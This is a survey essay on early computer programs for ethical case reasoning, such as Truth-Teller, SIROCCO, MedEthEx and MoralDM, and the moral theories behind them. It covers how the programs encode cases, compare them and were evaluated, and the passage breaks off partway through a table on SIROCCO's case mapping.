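# Early computer programs for ethical case reasoning

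## What the programs were for and the moral reasoning they modelled

Computer programs for ethical case reasoning help people decide what to do in a particular moral situation or learn how to think about one. Researchers began building them in the early 1990s, mostly at American universities, for engineers, doctors and students. The researchers took their ideas from the philosophical theory of duties, earlier AI work on legal argument, and medical ethics, where reasoning from cases was coming back into use.

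One of the dilemmas that McLaren and Ashley (1995) gave their program Truth-Teller, in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, concerns Victor, a young lawyer who runs his own business. A client needs a complex legal transaction of a kind Victor has never handled, and Victor must decide whether to say so. The client has a claim to know how experienced the lawyer is, and might come to harm by not knowing. Telling the client could also earn Victor some goodwill, but it could put his fee and professional standing at risk.

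Researchers tried several ways for a program to help Victor. It could compare his case with another and point out where the two differ, or search his profession's rules and past rulings for anything relevant to inexperience. It could take him through a decision procedure, a fixed sequence of steps for analysing a case and reaching a judgment. Or it could work out which of his duties is stronger and give him a verdict, a statement of which action is right. The programs started from a case, a description of a particular situation in which someone must decide what to do, with or without a judgment attached. Most of them could not read the story itself, so a person had to write an encoding of it, a structured description in the program's own terms.

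### Advising people and governing machines

The neighbouring field of machine ethics is about the behaviour of machines themselves. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson define it that way in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009) and contrast it with computer ethics, which is about how people use machines. The field's boundary is blurry. Zhong, Song and colleagues survey work on making machines act morally in *Computational Machine Ethics* (2025), but they include advising people among the goals of researchers in the field. Bruce McLaren, who built two of the Pittsburgh programs, opens *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) by asking how machines could support human ethical reasoning or even replace it.

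The Andersons, a philosopher and a computer scientist, used a single principle in two programs. A computer learned the principle from ethicists' judgments about patients who refuse treatment. MedEthEx uses it to advise someone who faces such a refusal. EthEl uses it to determine when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to notify a supervisor.

Giving advice and acting carry different risks. A doctor can ignore bad advice, but a patient whom EthEl wrongly leaves alone may never learn that there was a decision to question. An adviser can also be useful without reaching a conclusion, whereas a machine in charge of reminders either sends one or doesn't. For this reason, Anderson and Anderson accept that machines should probably not act where ethicists have reached no consensus. Restricting advice in the same way would rule it out in many of the cases where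 people most want it. Truth-Teller avoids the problem because it never tells Victor what to do.

### Why the builders did not simply write down the rules

An obvious design would be to store the right moral theory as a set of rules and have the computer deduce an answer from the facts of each case. Some philosophers of the 1970s hoped to do applied ethics in much this way, without the computer. *Principles and Particularity* (Arras 1994) explains why clinicians had little use for the results. An ethicist could tell a doctor what a Kantian would do and what a utilitarian would do, but this doesn't help a doctor who hasn't chosen between the two theories. The ethicist could instead defend one theory first, but two thousand years of debate have not settled which theory is right. Even people who shared a theory would still disagree about the likely consequences of a treatment or the value of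 different forms of life.

Agreement on the rules would not be enough either. Suppose everyone accepts that a lawyer must tell a client whatever the client needs to know to make an informed choice. A logic program can store that rule easily. To apply it to Victor, however, the program also needs the premise that his inexperience is something the client needs to know, and Victor is unsure whether it is. Such a rule is open-textured, meaning that its wording does not determine which situations it covers.

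McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, considers it difficult, if not impossible, to define moral principles by stating conditions from which one could deduce when they apply. He instead draws on how experts explain a decision. They link a principle to specific facts of the case, which McLaren calls operationalization. Over many cases, these links amount to an extensional definition, which defines the principle by the cases to which people have applied it. His program SIROCCO uses such links to find material relevant to a new case.

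Rules can also conflict. Anderson and Anderson imagine that you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today, and that a friend you owe a favour calls because her car has broken down. If "keep your promises" and "return favours" are rules without exceptions, and you cannot do both, they produce a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic. One can add an exception for this case, but the next pair of conflicting rules will need another.

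McLaren and Ashley classify ethics, like law, as a "weak analytic" domain, where people must justify their decisions by argument but cannot prove an answer correct.

### Reasoning from clear cases

Casuistry is moral reasoning that starts from clear cases and judges doubtful ones by comparison. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin argued for its revival in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). In their view, moral understanding lies primarily in recognising typical examples of fairness and unfairness, or of truth-telling and lying, that even a small child can judge at a glance. Casuists call such examples paradigm cases. Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* (1991) describes placing a doubtful case in a series of similar cases and judging it by its similarities to the paradigm and its differences from it.

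In the 1970s, Toulmin had seen apparent support for this while working for a national commission on the ethics of research with human subjects. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) quotes his recollection that the eleven commissioners usually agreed, even on quite detailed recommendations, but that when they asked what principles lay behind their agreement, the Catholics gave Catholic principles and the humanists gave humanist ones. This is suggestive, but I and others find it thin support for a theory of moral knowledge.

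Members of a commission have practical reasons to agree, and Benjamin distinguishes consensus from compromise, in which people endorse a position that differs from their own view. Beauchamp (1994) notes in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* that the same commission also later published general principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice).

In 1988, the medical ethicist Carson Strong set out a version of casuistry in steps, which made it the most useful version for someone who wanted to write a program. McLaren and Ashley list five steps. The applications to Victor are added here as illustrations.

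1. Identify the middle-level principles and role-specific duties that bear on the situation. A middle-level principle is narrower than a moral theory and broader than a rule for one kind of event. Victor has a lawyer's duty to keep clients informed.
2. Identify the possible courses of action. Victor could tell the client, keep quiet, or bring in a more experienced colleague.
3. Identify the factors, that is, the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. Here they might include the difficulty of the work and how much the client would lose if it went wrong.
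4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or invented, in which that option would be justifiable, and the principle that would justify it. A surgeon about to attempt a dangerous operation for the first time should tell the patient. A lawyer who is drafting a simple will in a slightly unfamiliar format need not mention it.
5. Compare the case at hand with the paradigms and determine which it is closest to, judging by the factors.

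The fourth step requires more than one paradigm, so that a person can't just pick the one that gives the desired answer. The fifth step is the hardest. Victor's task is difficult, like the surgeon's, but no lives depend on it, and the procedure has no formula for weighing the difficulty against the lower stakes. Truth-Teller makes the kind of comparison that the fifth step requires, but McLaren and Ashley did not claim that it carried out the other four.

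Ashley and Keefer (1996), in *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction*, also note that casuists put great weight on describing a dilemma correctly, because the choice of action follows from the description. This is a problem for a program that works on an encoding. Whoever wrote the encoding has already decided which facts matter, and so has done much of the casuist's work.

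### Duties, principles and the movement between them

The Andersons began from W. D. Ross's theory of duties. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued that people have several basic duties and that none of them always comes first. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) lists his seven: keeping promises, making amends for wrongs, gratitude, justice, promoting the good of others, improving one's own character, and not harming others. Each is a prima facie duty, which binds unless a stronger duty in the same situation overrides it. The Latin phrase means "at first glance", which is a little misleading, because the duty to keep a promise still has weight when a more urgent duty overrides it.

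Ross relied on intuition to decide which of two conflicting duties is stronger. Anderson and Anderson thought this inadequate for people as well as for machines. A person may have no intuition about a case, two people may have opposite ones, and most of us tend to favour whichever duty lets us do what we already wanted to do. The Andersons therefore looked for an explicit principle for deciding between conflicting duties.

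They took the duties for their first attempt from medical ethics. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), had grouped the norms of the field under four principles:

- respect for autonomy, meaning respect for people's capacity to make their own decisions;
- nonmaleficence, or avoiding harm to others;
- beneficence, which covers providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs;
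- justice, the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs.

MedEthEx uses the first three. Like Ross's duties, the four have no fixed order of priority.

Beauchamp is much less hopeful than the Andersons about an explicit rule for conflicts. He thinks judgment is unavoidable when one principle has to give way to another. He recommends specification, which means adding content to a principle until it can guide action. For example, a doctor who also does research owes care to present patients and knowledge to future ones. One might specify that doctors may take on both roles towards the same patients only if they disclose this and any conflict of interest it creates. This will settle some cases, but others will need further specification. On Beauchamp's view, then, a principle that a computer learned from one type of dilemma could be a good specification for that type without being a general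 method of weighing duties.

The Andersons took their method of arriving at a principle from John Rawls, who in 1951 described generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the generalisation on further cases and repeating the process. Philosophers call the developed form of this method reflective equilibrium. In Beauchamp's account, one revises both considered judgments and principles until they fit together. The procedure that Anderson and Anderson planned for their later work is more one-sided. If ethicists recommended different actions in two cases with the same encoding, they would conclude that the encoding lacked a relevant feature or that its scale was too coarse. They do not discuss the possibility that the ethicists are mistaken. Their later program GenEth develops a principle through this kind of dialogue with an ethicist.

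Casuists and defenders of principles often argued with each other in these years, but a program builder did not have to choose between them. Beauchamp thought the two approaches compatible. In Arras's account, principles guide judgments about cases, and those judgments help to fix what the principles mean. McLaren and Ashley wanted their program to apply a small, concrete version of this idea by comparing cases to decide whether a principle applies more strongly in one than in another.

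### Case-based reasoning and its start in law

Case-based reasoning is the AI method of handling a new problem by finding, comparing and adapting stored past cases. It is attractive in fields such as law, where people have plenty of worked examples but few dependable general rules. Kevin Ashley wrote his doctoral dissertation on it at the University of Massachusetts before working with McLaren in Pittsburgh. At Massachusetts, he and Edwina Rissland built HYPO, a program that deals with trade secret cases, in which one firm accuses another of misusing its confidential knowledge.

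*Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes three mechanisms. The most important is the dimension, a respect in which the facts can favour one side more or less, such as how many outsiders the owner had already told the secret. HYPO records which dimensions apply to a new dispute in a case-analysis-record. It arranges past cases in a claim lattice, with those that share the most dimensions with the dispute closest to it. HYPO can use the lattice to construct the sort of argument lawyers make. It cites a close case that one side won, answers for the opponent by pointing to a difference or a counterexample, and then replies to that answer. It can also vary the facts to produce hypothetical cases, which give the program its name.

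Like HYPO, Truth-Teller argues both ways from similarities and differences, but its cases lack the authority of HYPO's, which courts have decided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* distinguishes between judges following an earlier decision because the new case is the same and following it because the new case is merely similar. Victor's case comes with no decision to follow. Engineering is closer to law in this respect. The National Society of Professional Engineers has a board that publishes its judgments on ethical cases and supports them by citing code provisions, the numbered rules in a profession's code of ethics. These judgments can serve as precedents, which are past cases that an authority has judged and that people use to think about new ones. SIROCCO works with these judgments. Even so, Ashley and Keefer acknowledge that case-based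 reasoning is less formalised and more controversial in ethics than in law.

### The main programs

The most recent program, ProEthica, returns to McLaren's design. It uses large language models to extract encodings from published ethics opinions, and people review the vocabulary (Rauch, 2026, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation*). The dates below are from early publications on each program.

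| Date | Program | Builders | Field | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | HYPO | Ashley and Rissland | Trade secret law | Argue from past cases |
| 1995 | Truth-Teller | McLaren and Ashley | Dilemmas about telling the truth | Compare two cases |
| 1998 | HARPS | Searing | Engineering | Lead the user through a decision procedure |
| 1999 | SIROCCO | McLaren | Engineering | Retrieve precedents and code provisions |
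| 2001 | PETE | Goldin, Ashley and Pinkus | Ethics teaching | Support students' analysis of cases |
| 2005 | MedEthEx | Anderson, Anderson and Armen | Medicine | Learn a principle for conflicting duties and advise by it |
| 2006 | Neural network (unnamed) | Guarini | General ethics | Classify actions as permissible or impermissible |
| 2007 | Multi-agent decision aid | Robbins and Wallace | General ethics | Support a user in solving an ethical problem |
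| 2014 | GenEth | Anderson and Anderson | Several fields | Build a principle in dialogue with an ethicist |
| 2022 | METHAD | Meier and colleagues | Medicine | Learn numerical weights from cases and advise by them |
| 2025–2026 | ProEthica | Rauch and colleagues | Engineering | Encode cases with language models and retrieve precedents |

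## Comparing two cases: Truth-Teller

Truth-Teller takes two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes a few paragraphs on their similarities and differences. The last step of Strong's procedure calls for this kind of comparison. In McLaren and Ashley's main example, the program compares Victor, the lawyer who has never done the work his client needs, with Terry, who coaches a Little League team. Halfway through the season, Terry discovers that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

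In both cases a man stands to gain from saying nothing, and his silence would be unfair to someone else, though one case involves a legal transaction and the other a children's league. To find this resemblance, the program needs a vocabulary in which a client's right to information and the rules of a game both count as matters of fairness.

### What goes into an encoding

The input for each case is a semantic network, a set of objects joined by labelled links. The network includes a truth teller, who has to decide whether to tell the truth; a truth receiver, who would hear it; and anyone else the decision affects. In Terry's case, the receiver is the league authority, and the others are Sammie, his teammates and the players on other teams.

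McLaren and Ashley drew up a taxonomy of about 80 relationships between these people, including family, commercial and acquaintance relationships. It groups the specific relationships under more abstract types, such as high-trust, minimal-trust and authority relationships. Once the encoding records that Victor is the client's attorney, the program can infer that the client is entitled to expect a lot from him.

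The encoding also lists what the truth teller could do. These options always include telling the truth and some way of not telling it, either lying or staying silent. Some cases have a further option, as in another stored dilemma, where Rick knows that his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but could talk to his father first.

Each action has supporting reasons, which form a hierarchy. McLaren and Ashley based the four general reasons at the top on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. Every more specific reason descends from one of these. A reason has three other properties: how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. Reasons can be selfish or unprincipled, because the program is supposed to distinguish these from better ones.

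| | Victor | Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons to tell the truth | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know about a professional's inexperience; avoiding unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Setting the children an example of honesty; fairness under the rules of the game |
| Reasons to stay silent | Financial gain; professional status | A competitive advantage for the team; sparing Sammie distress |

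The program cannot add reasons of its own, so whoever encoded Terry's case had to notice that children might learn from what he does. This is one of the main points in the comparison.

### From two encodings to a written comparison

The program works through four phases in sequence, which McLaren and Ashley call alignment, qualification, marshaling and interpretation.

**Alignment** pairs up the parts of the two cases. Telling the truth is the same action in both, so the program links Victor's action to Terry's. Victor's two disclosure reasons differ from Terry's reason about the rules of the game, but all three fall under fairness higher in the hierarchy, so the program links them there as an abstract match. Terry's wish to set the children an example has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a distinction.

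**Qualification** adds information about strength. The program starts with each reason by itself. It tags the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience as follows:

- high in trust and duty, because a professional adviser owes it to a client;
- principled, because the program stores a principle that professionals should disclose inexperience to people who depend on them;
- altruistic, because it benefits the client rather than Victor;
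- average in criticality, because the story mentions no critical consequences.

Terry's reason about the rules gets the same tags, except that trust and duty are only average between a coach and the players on other teams. The program then compares the reasons it has matched. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. X has higher criticality than Y.
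2. X is ahead of Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and is behind Y on none of them.

Fairness is a stronger reason for telling the truth in Victor's case than in Terry's, because it ranks higher on trust and duty and equally on criticality, altruism and principle.

The rule contains no numbers and leaves many pairs of reasons unranked. If one reason involves more trust and the other is more altruistic, neither is stronger unless they differ in criticality. If criticality is not one of the qualifiers in the second condition, the rule can also make each of two reasons stronger than the other. This happens, for example, when Y has more critical consequences but X involves more trust and the two are otherwise equal. McLaren and Ashley presumably meant criticality to come first.

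In this way, the program ranks the same general reason as it appears in two cases. It does not rank different reasons within one case, such as the client's right to know against Victor's fee, which is the comparison Victor would need for a verdict.

**Marshaling** selects what to put in the text. The program first assigns the pair to one of five comparison contexts:

1. The dilemmas are comparable because they share similar reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it. The match may be exact or abstract.
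2. The dilemmas are comparable because their possible consequences are similarly critical.
3. Only some reasons are comparable. The cases share a reason for telling the truth or a reason for not telling it, but not both.
4. The dilemmas are incomparable because no similar reasons support the same action in both.
5. The dilemmas are incomparable because their possible consequences differ in how critical they are.

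Victor and Terry fall under the first context because they share fairness as a reason to speak and benefit as a reason not to. In this context, the program lists the similarities first, then collects material for arguing that Victor has the better case for telling the truth and material for arguing that Terry does. It treats fairness as a similarity at the general level and also as a difference, because fairness is a stronger reason in Victor's case.

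**Interpretation** turns the selected material into English. The program follows a path through a network of sentence types, which has a separate part for each context, and produces roughly one sentence at each step.

The finished text describes the two dilemmas as similar, lists the reasons they share, and then gives arguments on both sides. The one argument for Victor is the greater trust and duty between lawyer and client. There are four for Terry. The first two are that he can set an example for children and that the competitive advantage from staying silent is probably small. The third and fourth are that all his reasons for telling the truth are principled and that all are altruistic, whereas Victor's hope for goodwill is neither principled nor altruistic.

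Under this treatment of goodwill, Victor's hope of future business counts against him twice in the comparison, even though it is one more reason for him to be honest. If the encoder deleted it, all his remaining reasons would be principled and Terry would lose that advantage. The program is comparing the quality of the two men's motives here, which is reasonable, but a bad motive for disclosure doesn't weaken the client's claim to disclosure.

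The text also leaves out the possible future harm to Victor's client, even though this harm seems to strengthen Victor's side and Terry's encoding has no matching reason for telling the truth.

### Victor and Josh

Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer on the run. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives. The third, Judy, is Josh's neighbour, and the man asks where she lives.

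Truth-Teller assigns Victor and Josh to the fifth context. Its text opens with the point that the consequences of Josh's decision are "life critical", which makes the dilemmas difficult to compare. It gives Josh's reasons for not telling the truth, which are the danger to Judy's life and the distress her family would suffer. It then lists Victor's reasons for and against telling the truth and describes them as far less critical. This list includes the possible harm to Victor's client, which was missing from the comparison with Terry. The text contains no argument that either man has a stronger basis for honesty than the other.

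This seems right, since a program that simply counted shared features could end up using Josh's excellent reasons for lying to excuse Victor's silence. Josh's dilemma is a clear case in which someone may withhold the truth, so it could serve as a paradigm. A casuist would probably also ask why its justification doesn't carry over to Victor. This is partly because the stakes are low in Victor's case, and partly because his client has a claim to the information and the murderer has none. The program's text does not include that difference in their claims.

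### The 1995 evaluation

McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists, including Carson Strong and Matt Keefer, to grade the program's comparisons. Keefer published with Ashley the following year, so the panel was not entirely independent of the project.

In the first experiment, the ethicists read 22 texts. Truth-Teller generated 20 of them, about pairs of cases selected at random. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor each wrote one. The ethicists knew that the set contained both human and computer texts but did not know how many there were of each or which were which. They were to grade the texts like short answers from college undergraduates and to ignore clumsy wording unless it seriously affected the substance. They gave each text three grades from 1 to 10, for reasonableness, completeness and sensitivity to context.

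In the second experiment, the ethicists read five more of the program's texts, which compared Victor with five different people, including Terry and Josh. They graded these as a set.

| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, Victor and others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

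The human average depends heavily on one very good text, which scored 9, 8.8 and 8.8. The other human text must therefore have scored about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, much closer to the program's average. Two of the program's texts scored higher than this second human text on all three measures. Two human texts are too few to say much about how far the program fell short of people in general.

McLaren and Ashley make this point themselves. They add that the human writers and the program did not compare the same pairs of cases, so the humans may have had easier ones. They thought a stricter design would be premature, because they wanted to learn whether the program's output was within the human range and how to improve it. They concluded that Truth-Teller was "somewhat successful" and that its comparisons were mostly reasonable, though not as good as the humans'.

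The second experiment was meant to test whether the program adjusts what it writes about one case when the other case changes. Sensitivity to context had been its lowest score in the first experiment and was now its highest. McLaren and Ashley think the grades improved at least partly because the ethicists understood the program's task better after seeing Victor's case repeatedly. That is plausible, because the change from the Terry text to the Josh text is obvious to anyone who reads them together. But this experiment included no human texts, and a rise of less than one point among five graders is small.

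The written criticisms are probably more informative than the grades. Several ethicists objected that the program never generates "what if" questions. It treats the encoded facts as fixed, whereas a person thinking about Victor would soon wonder whether it would matter if an experienced colleague could check his work, or if the client could easily go elsewhere. McLaren and Ashley replied that this would require a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors. They considered varying the facts of a case, as HYPO does.

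The ethicists also doubted some of the abstract matches. One questioned the program's use of "producing benefit" to connect professional status with financial gain. McLaren and Ashley offer two explanations. The hierarchy might lack a more specific category, such as selfish benefits from a job. Or people might normally think in terms of exact matches between reasons, in which case the program would need a way to determine when an abstract match is worth mentioning. The second possibility is more serious for Truth-Teller, because almost any two dilemmas will share a reason as general as benefit or harm, and the comparison of Victor with Terry depends on such matches.

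### MoralDM and comparison by structure

In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) at Northwestern University present MoralDM, a program that compares moral cases without a hierarchy of reasons. They designed it to make the choices that people make in psychological experiments. Unlike Truth-Teller, they write, MoralDM uses past cases to guide its own reasoning and does not advise anyone.

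One of its dilemmas is set during a famine, when a convoy of trucks is taking food to the refugees in one camp. Diverting the convoy to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most participants in the original experiment were unwilling to divert it. Psychologists explain such answers by sacred values, which people refuse to trade off whatever the consequences. The sacred value here is that one must not cause a death.

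To enter a dilemma, a researcher rewrites it in simplified English, and a language system translates it into logical statements with some human help. Dehghani and colleagues wanted to avoid what they call tailorability, the risk that someone who encodes a case by hand will choose a representation to make the example work. The program also draws on 1.2 million stored facts about everyday objects, people and events.

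MoralDM then adds up the outcomes. Diverting the convoy has a utility of 900 and doing nothing has a utility of −900. Two utilities A and B count as close if

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|),

where k is between 0 and 1 and a higher k makes the program less sensitive to quantity. A sacred value raises k. In the convoy case k goes from 0 to 1, and Dehghani and colleagues report that the two utilities then count as close. (The formula as published does not give this result. The difference between 900 and −900 is 1,800, and the right-hand side is 900 even when k is 1.)

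One part of the program applies explicit rules to the outcome of this step. It picks the option with the highest utility if no sacred value is involved, or if one is involved but the utilities differ by an order of magnitude. If a sacred value is involved and the utilities are close, it picks the option that does not violate the value, which for the convoy means doing nothing.

Another part works by analogy, using the Structure-Mapping Engine, a general program that aligns two descriptions by the relations they contain. It gives more weight to relations that are themselves connected, such as one event causing another, than to superficial features. MoralDM has a stored dilemma about moving funds from a road safety program that saves 50 lives a year to another area where they would save 200. This dilemma and the one about trucks have unrelated subjects, but both offer a choice between inaction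 and an act that saves many people and causes the death of fewer. The engine maps one structure onto the other and carries over the earlier decision to do nothing. MoralDM accepts an analogy only if the similarity score is high enough and the utilities are related in the same way in both cases. It chooses the option supported by the most analogies, but if rules and analogies disagree, it follows the rules.

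In the first test, MoralDM agreed with the participants on all eight dilemmas. In the second, it agreed on 11 of 12, although the researchers had to encode eight of the 12 by hand because the language system could not translate them. The rules alone produced eight correct answers there, and analogy alone produced 11. In a dilemma about Israeli settlements, for instance, the rules failed because nothing in the program marked the land as a sacred value, but an analogy with cases such as one about a nature preserve could make up for this. A third test varied the number of stored cases. With more cases, correct answers by analogy increased steadily, while wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, a change that was not statistically significant.

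In these results, a "correct" decision is one that matches the choice of most participants, a definition given in the companion paper *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008). This standard suits a psychological model, and in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (2009), Dehghani later used the program to simulate the results of experiments with Iranian and American participants. It would be a strange standard for a program that gives advice. Someone deciding about the convoy may want to know whether the common reluctance to divert it is justified, and a program that reproduces the reluctance cannot help with that.

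The scores are also less impressive than they look. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) tested an extension of MoralDM on eight dilemmas and excluded the group's other dilemmas because the right answer to them was always to do nothing. The excluded dilemmas seem to include the 12 from the second test. If so, a program that always recommended inaction would have got all 12 right.

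Their eight dilemmas are harder because they come in pairs that are easy to confuse. In one, a bomb in a restaurant threatens nine guests, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted throwing the bomb and rejected throwing the guest, yet a program that looks for the most similar stored case will tend to match each dilemma with the other. Blass and Forbus had the program merge similar cases into generalizations, in which details that vary from case to case, such as whether the danger is a bomb or a trolley, lose their influence. With five to seven stored cases, the program gave more correct answers using generalizations than using individual cases, and it did as well as when it searched through every case. Because of a consistency check, the program could only answer correctly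 or fail to answer.

Blass and Forbus say that the program came to follow the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. This principle permits causing harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but not using the harm as a means. Nobody stored the principle as a decision rule, but before making any comparison, the program used hand-written rules to determine whether each action harmed someone as a means, and the solved cases included a statement of why the right choice was right. The researchers had thus already supplied the distinction between the patio and guest cases, much as Truth-Teller's encoder had supplied the children who might learn from Terry.

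## Finding precedents and code provisions: SIROCCO

Truth-Teller compares two cases that the user supplies. An engineer with a problem at work usually has only one case, her own, and wants to know whether her profession has dealt with anything like it before. McLaren built SIROCCO for this task. The user enters a new case, and the program returns precedents and code provisions that may be relevant. In *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, McLaren and Ashley (1999) say they intended it for both practising engineers and students.

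### The Board of Ethical Review

SIROCCO's precedents come from the Board of Ethical Review, which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) created in 1954 to explain how its code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. NSPE's president appoints the Board's seven members, all of whom are licensed engineers. By NSPE's count, the Board has now issued more than 650 opinions.

An opinion states the facts of a case and one or more questions about them. It lists the code provisions the Board considers relevant and discusses them, often referring to earlier opinions. It ends with a conclusion on each question.

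In NSPE's account of Case 90-5, the tenants of an apartment building are suing the owner over defects that make the building unpleasant to live in. The owner's attorney hires Engineer A to inspect the building and testify for the owner. Engineer A finds structural defects that the lawsuit doesn't mention and that he believes are an immediate threat to the tenants' safety. He tells the attorney, who replies that he must keep the information confidential because it is part of a lawsuit, and Engineer A complies. The Board concluded that complying was unethical.

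The code gives Engineer A reasons on both sides. It requires engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount. It also requires them to act as faithful agents of their clients, and not to reveal a client's information unless the client consents or the law or the code authorises or requires it.

Engineers could search the opinions without a computer. The reference guide from NSPE (2021), for example, indexes cases by code provision. Such an index works best for someone who already knows which provision matters, whereas SIROCCO starts from the facts of the case. Engineer A has just heard from a lawyer that his problem is about confidentiality. If he looks up the confidentiality provisions in the index, he may find what he needs, or he may find several opinions about trade secrets and conclude that the lawyer was right.

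### Defining a rule by its applications

One provision of the code requires engineers to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if someone overrules their judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property. The attorney told Engineer A to keep quiet about the danger but never disputed that the building was dangerous. The wording of the provision doesn't settle whether this counts as overruling Engineer A's judgment, and a longer definition of "overrule" would probably contain some other word with the same problem.

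McLaren therefore turned to extensional definitions. He built them from the Board's operationalizations, which are the links it makes between a provision and the facts of a case.

In simplified form, the extensional definition of a provision P after the Board has applied it in n cases is a set of pairs:

E(P) = {(c₁, F₁), (c₂, F₂), …, (cₙ, Fₙ)}

Here c₁ is the first case in which the Board applied P, and F₁ is the set of facts in that case that the Board tied to P. F₁ usually contains far fewer facts than the full case description. If a new case has facts that resemble those in F₁, F₂ or any of the other sets, P is a candidate for that case.

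McLaren's hypothesis was that these definitions, along with the Board's citations of past cases, can help predict which provisions and cases will be relevant to a new problem. This is weaker than saying that they determine whether a provision applies. The set E(P) has no boundary, so if a new case resembles nothing in it, P may be irrelevant, or the Board may never have had a similar case.

Past cases acquire meaning in the same way. A case can be a precedent for many things, and later opinions show which of its facts the Board thinks important. *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, a course text from EZ-pdh, reprints an opinion in which the Board discusses Case 82-5. An engineer at a defence company had reported excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, and his employer rejected the reports. The Board had ruled that he had a right to take his concerns further, as a matter of personal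 conscience, but no obligation to do so. In the later opinion, the Board stresses that Case 82-5 involved wasted public money and no danger to public health or safety. Anyone citing the case on behalf of Engineer A now has to address that distinction.

These are some of the main ways the Board connects rules to facts, with examples from these opinions and from Case 89-7, which also concerns an apartment building.

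- **Applying a provision to facts.** In Case 89-7, an engineer learns of defects that could injure the occupants of a building and tells only his client. The Board ties the duty to protect the public to his knowledge of the danger and his failure to inform the authorities.
- **Applying a past case to facts.** The Board cites an earlier case and identifies the facts that make it similar or different. Its remark that nobody was in danger in Case 82-5 is an example.
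- **Putting one provision ahead of another.** The engineer in Case 89-7 had agreed to keep his report confidential. The Board held that public safety came first, and pointed to the word "paramount" in the code.
- **Grouping provisions.** The general duty to the public and the more specific duty to notify an authority often belong together, because the specific duty tells an engineer how to carry out the general one.

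The third kind is especially useful to Engineer A. He would learn from a list of provisions that he has duties to the public and to his client, but he may well have known that already. An opinion that puts one duty ahead of the other in a case close to his own gives him an argument to take back to the attorney.

### Encoding a story as a sequence of events

People encode the facts for SIROCCO in what McLaren and Ashley call a limited but expressive language, using a web tool that helps them describe cases consistently. They write each case as a series of short statements. Each statement lists the people and things involved, the type of event, chosen from a fixed vocabulary, and when it happened relative to other events. They also mark the action whose ethics are in question.

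Here is roughly what this means for Engineer A. The wording is a simplified illustration and does not use the program's own vocabulary.

1. The tenants sue the owner.
2. The attorney hires Engineer A, after 1 begins.
3. Engineer A discovers a danger to the tenants, during 2.
4. Engineer A informs the attorney of the danger, after 3.
5. The attorney instructs Engineer A to keep the danger confidential, after 4.
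6. Engineer A withholds knowledge of the danger from the tenants and the authorities, after 5. *(Questioned.)*

The encoding of a stored case has another layer for the Board's operationalizations, which records the provisions and past cases the Board cited and which of the numbered facts it connected them to. A new case lacks this layer because nobody has judged it yet. SIROCCO is meant to suggest what the layer might contain.

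The order of events matters in ethics. If Engineer A had said nothing to the tenants in his first week and discovered the defects in his second, his silence in the first week would not have concealed them. McLaren and Ashley (2011), in *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*, explain that time-ordering helped determine whether someone had violated a norm and whether two cases were analogous beyond their surface facts.

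### Retrieval in two stages

Comparing the full structure of a new case with every stored case would be slow, so SIROCCO first makes a rough selection and then examines the selected cases more carefully.

The surface stage looks only at which types of event occur in each case. It ignores who did what to whom. One can think of each case as a list of numbers, with one number for each type of event in the vocabulary. If tᵢ and sᵢ are the numbers for event type i in the new case and a stored case, the dot product of the two lists measures their overlap:

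score = t₁s₁ + t₂s₂ + … + tₘsₘ

A stored case scores high if it shares many event types with the new one. For Engineer A's case, this should favour cases in which someone hires an engineer, the engineer discovers a problem and informs a client, and information stays secret. Case 89-7 fits well. Case 82-5, in which an engineer also reports a problem to the people he works for, without success, fits to some extent.

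The structural stage takes the best of these cases and tries to map each one onto the new case. Each person in the stored case must correspond to a person with the same role in the new one, and the events must fit this correspondence. For example, if someone in the new case discovers something and keeps quiet about it, the corresponding person in the stored case must also keep quiet about something he discovered. Event types belong to a hierarchy, much like the reasons in Truth-Teller, so the program can match events that are similar but not identical.

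Case 89-7 maps onto Engineer A's situation as follows.

| Element | Engineer A's case (90-5) | Stored case (89-7) |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Building owner, through his attorney | Owner who wants to sell the building |
| People at risk | Tenants | Occupants |
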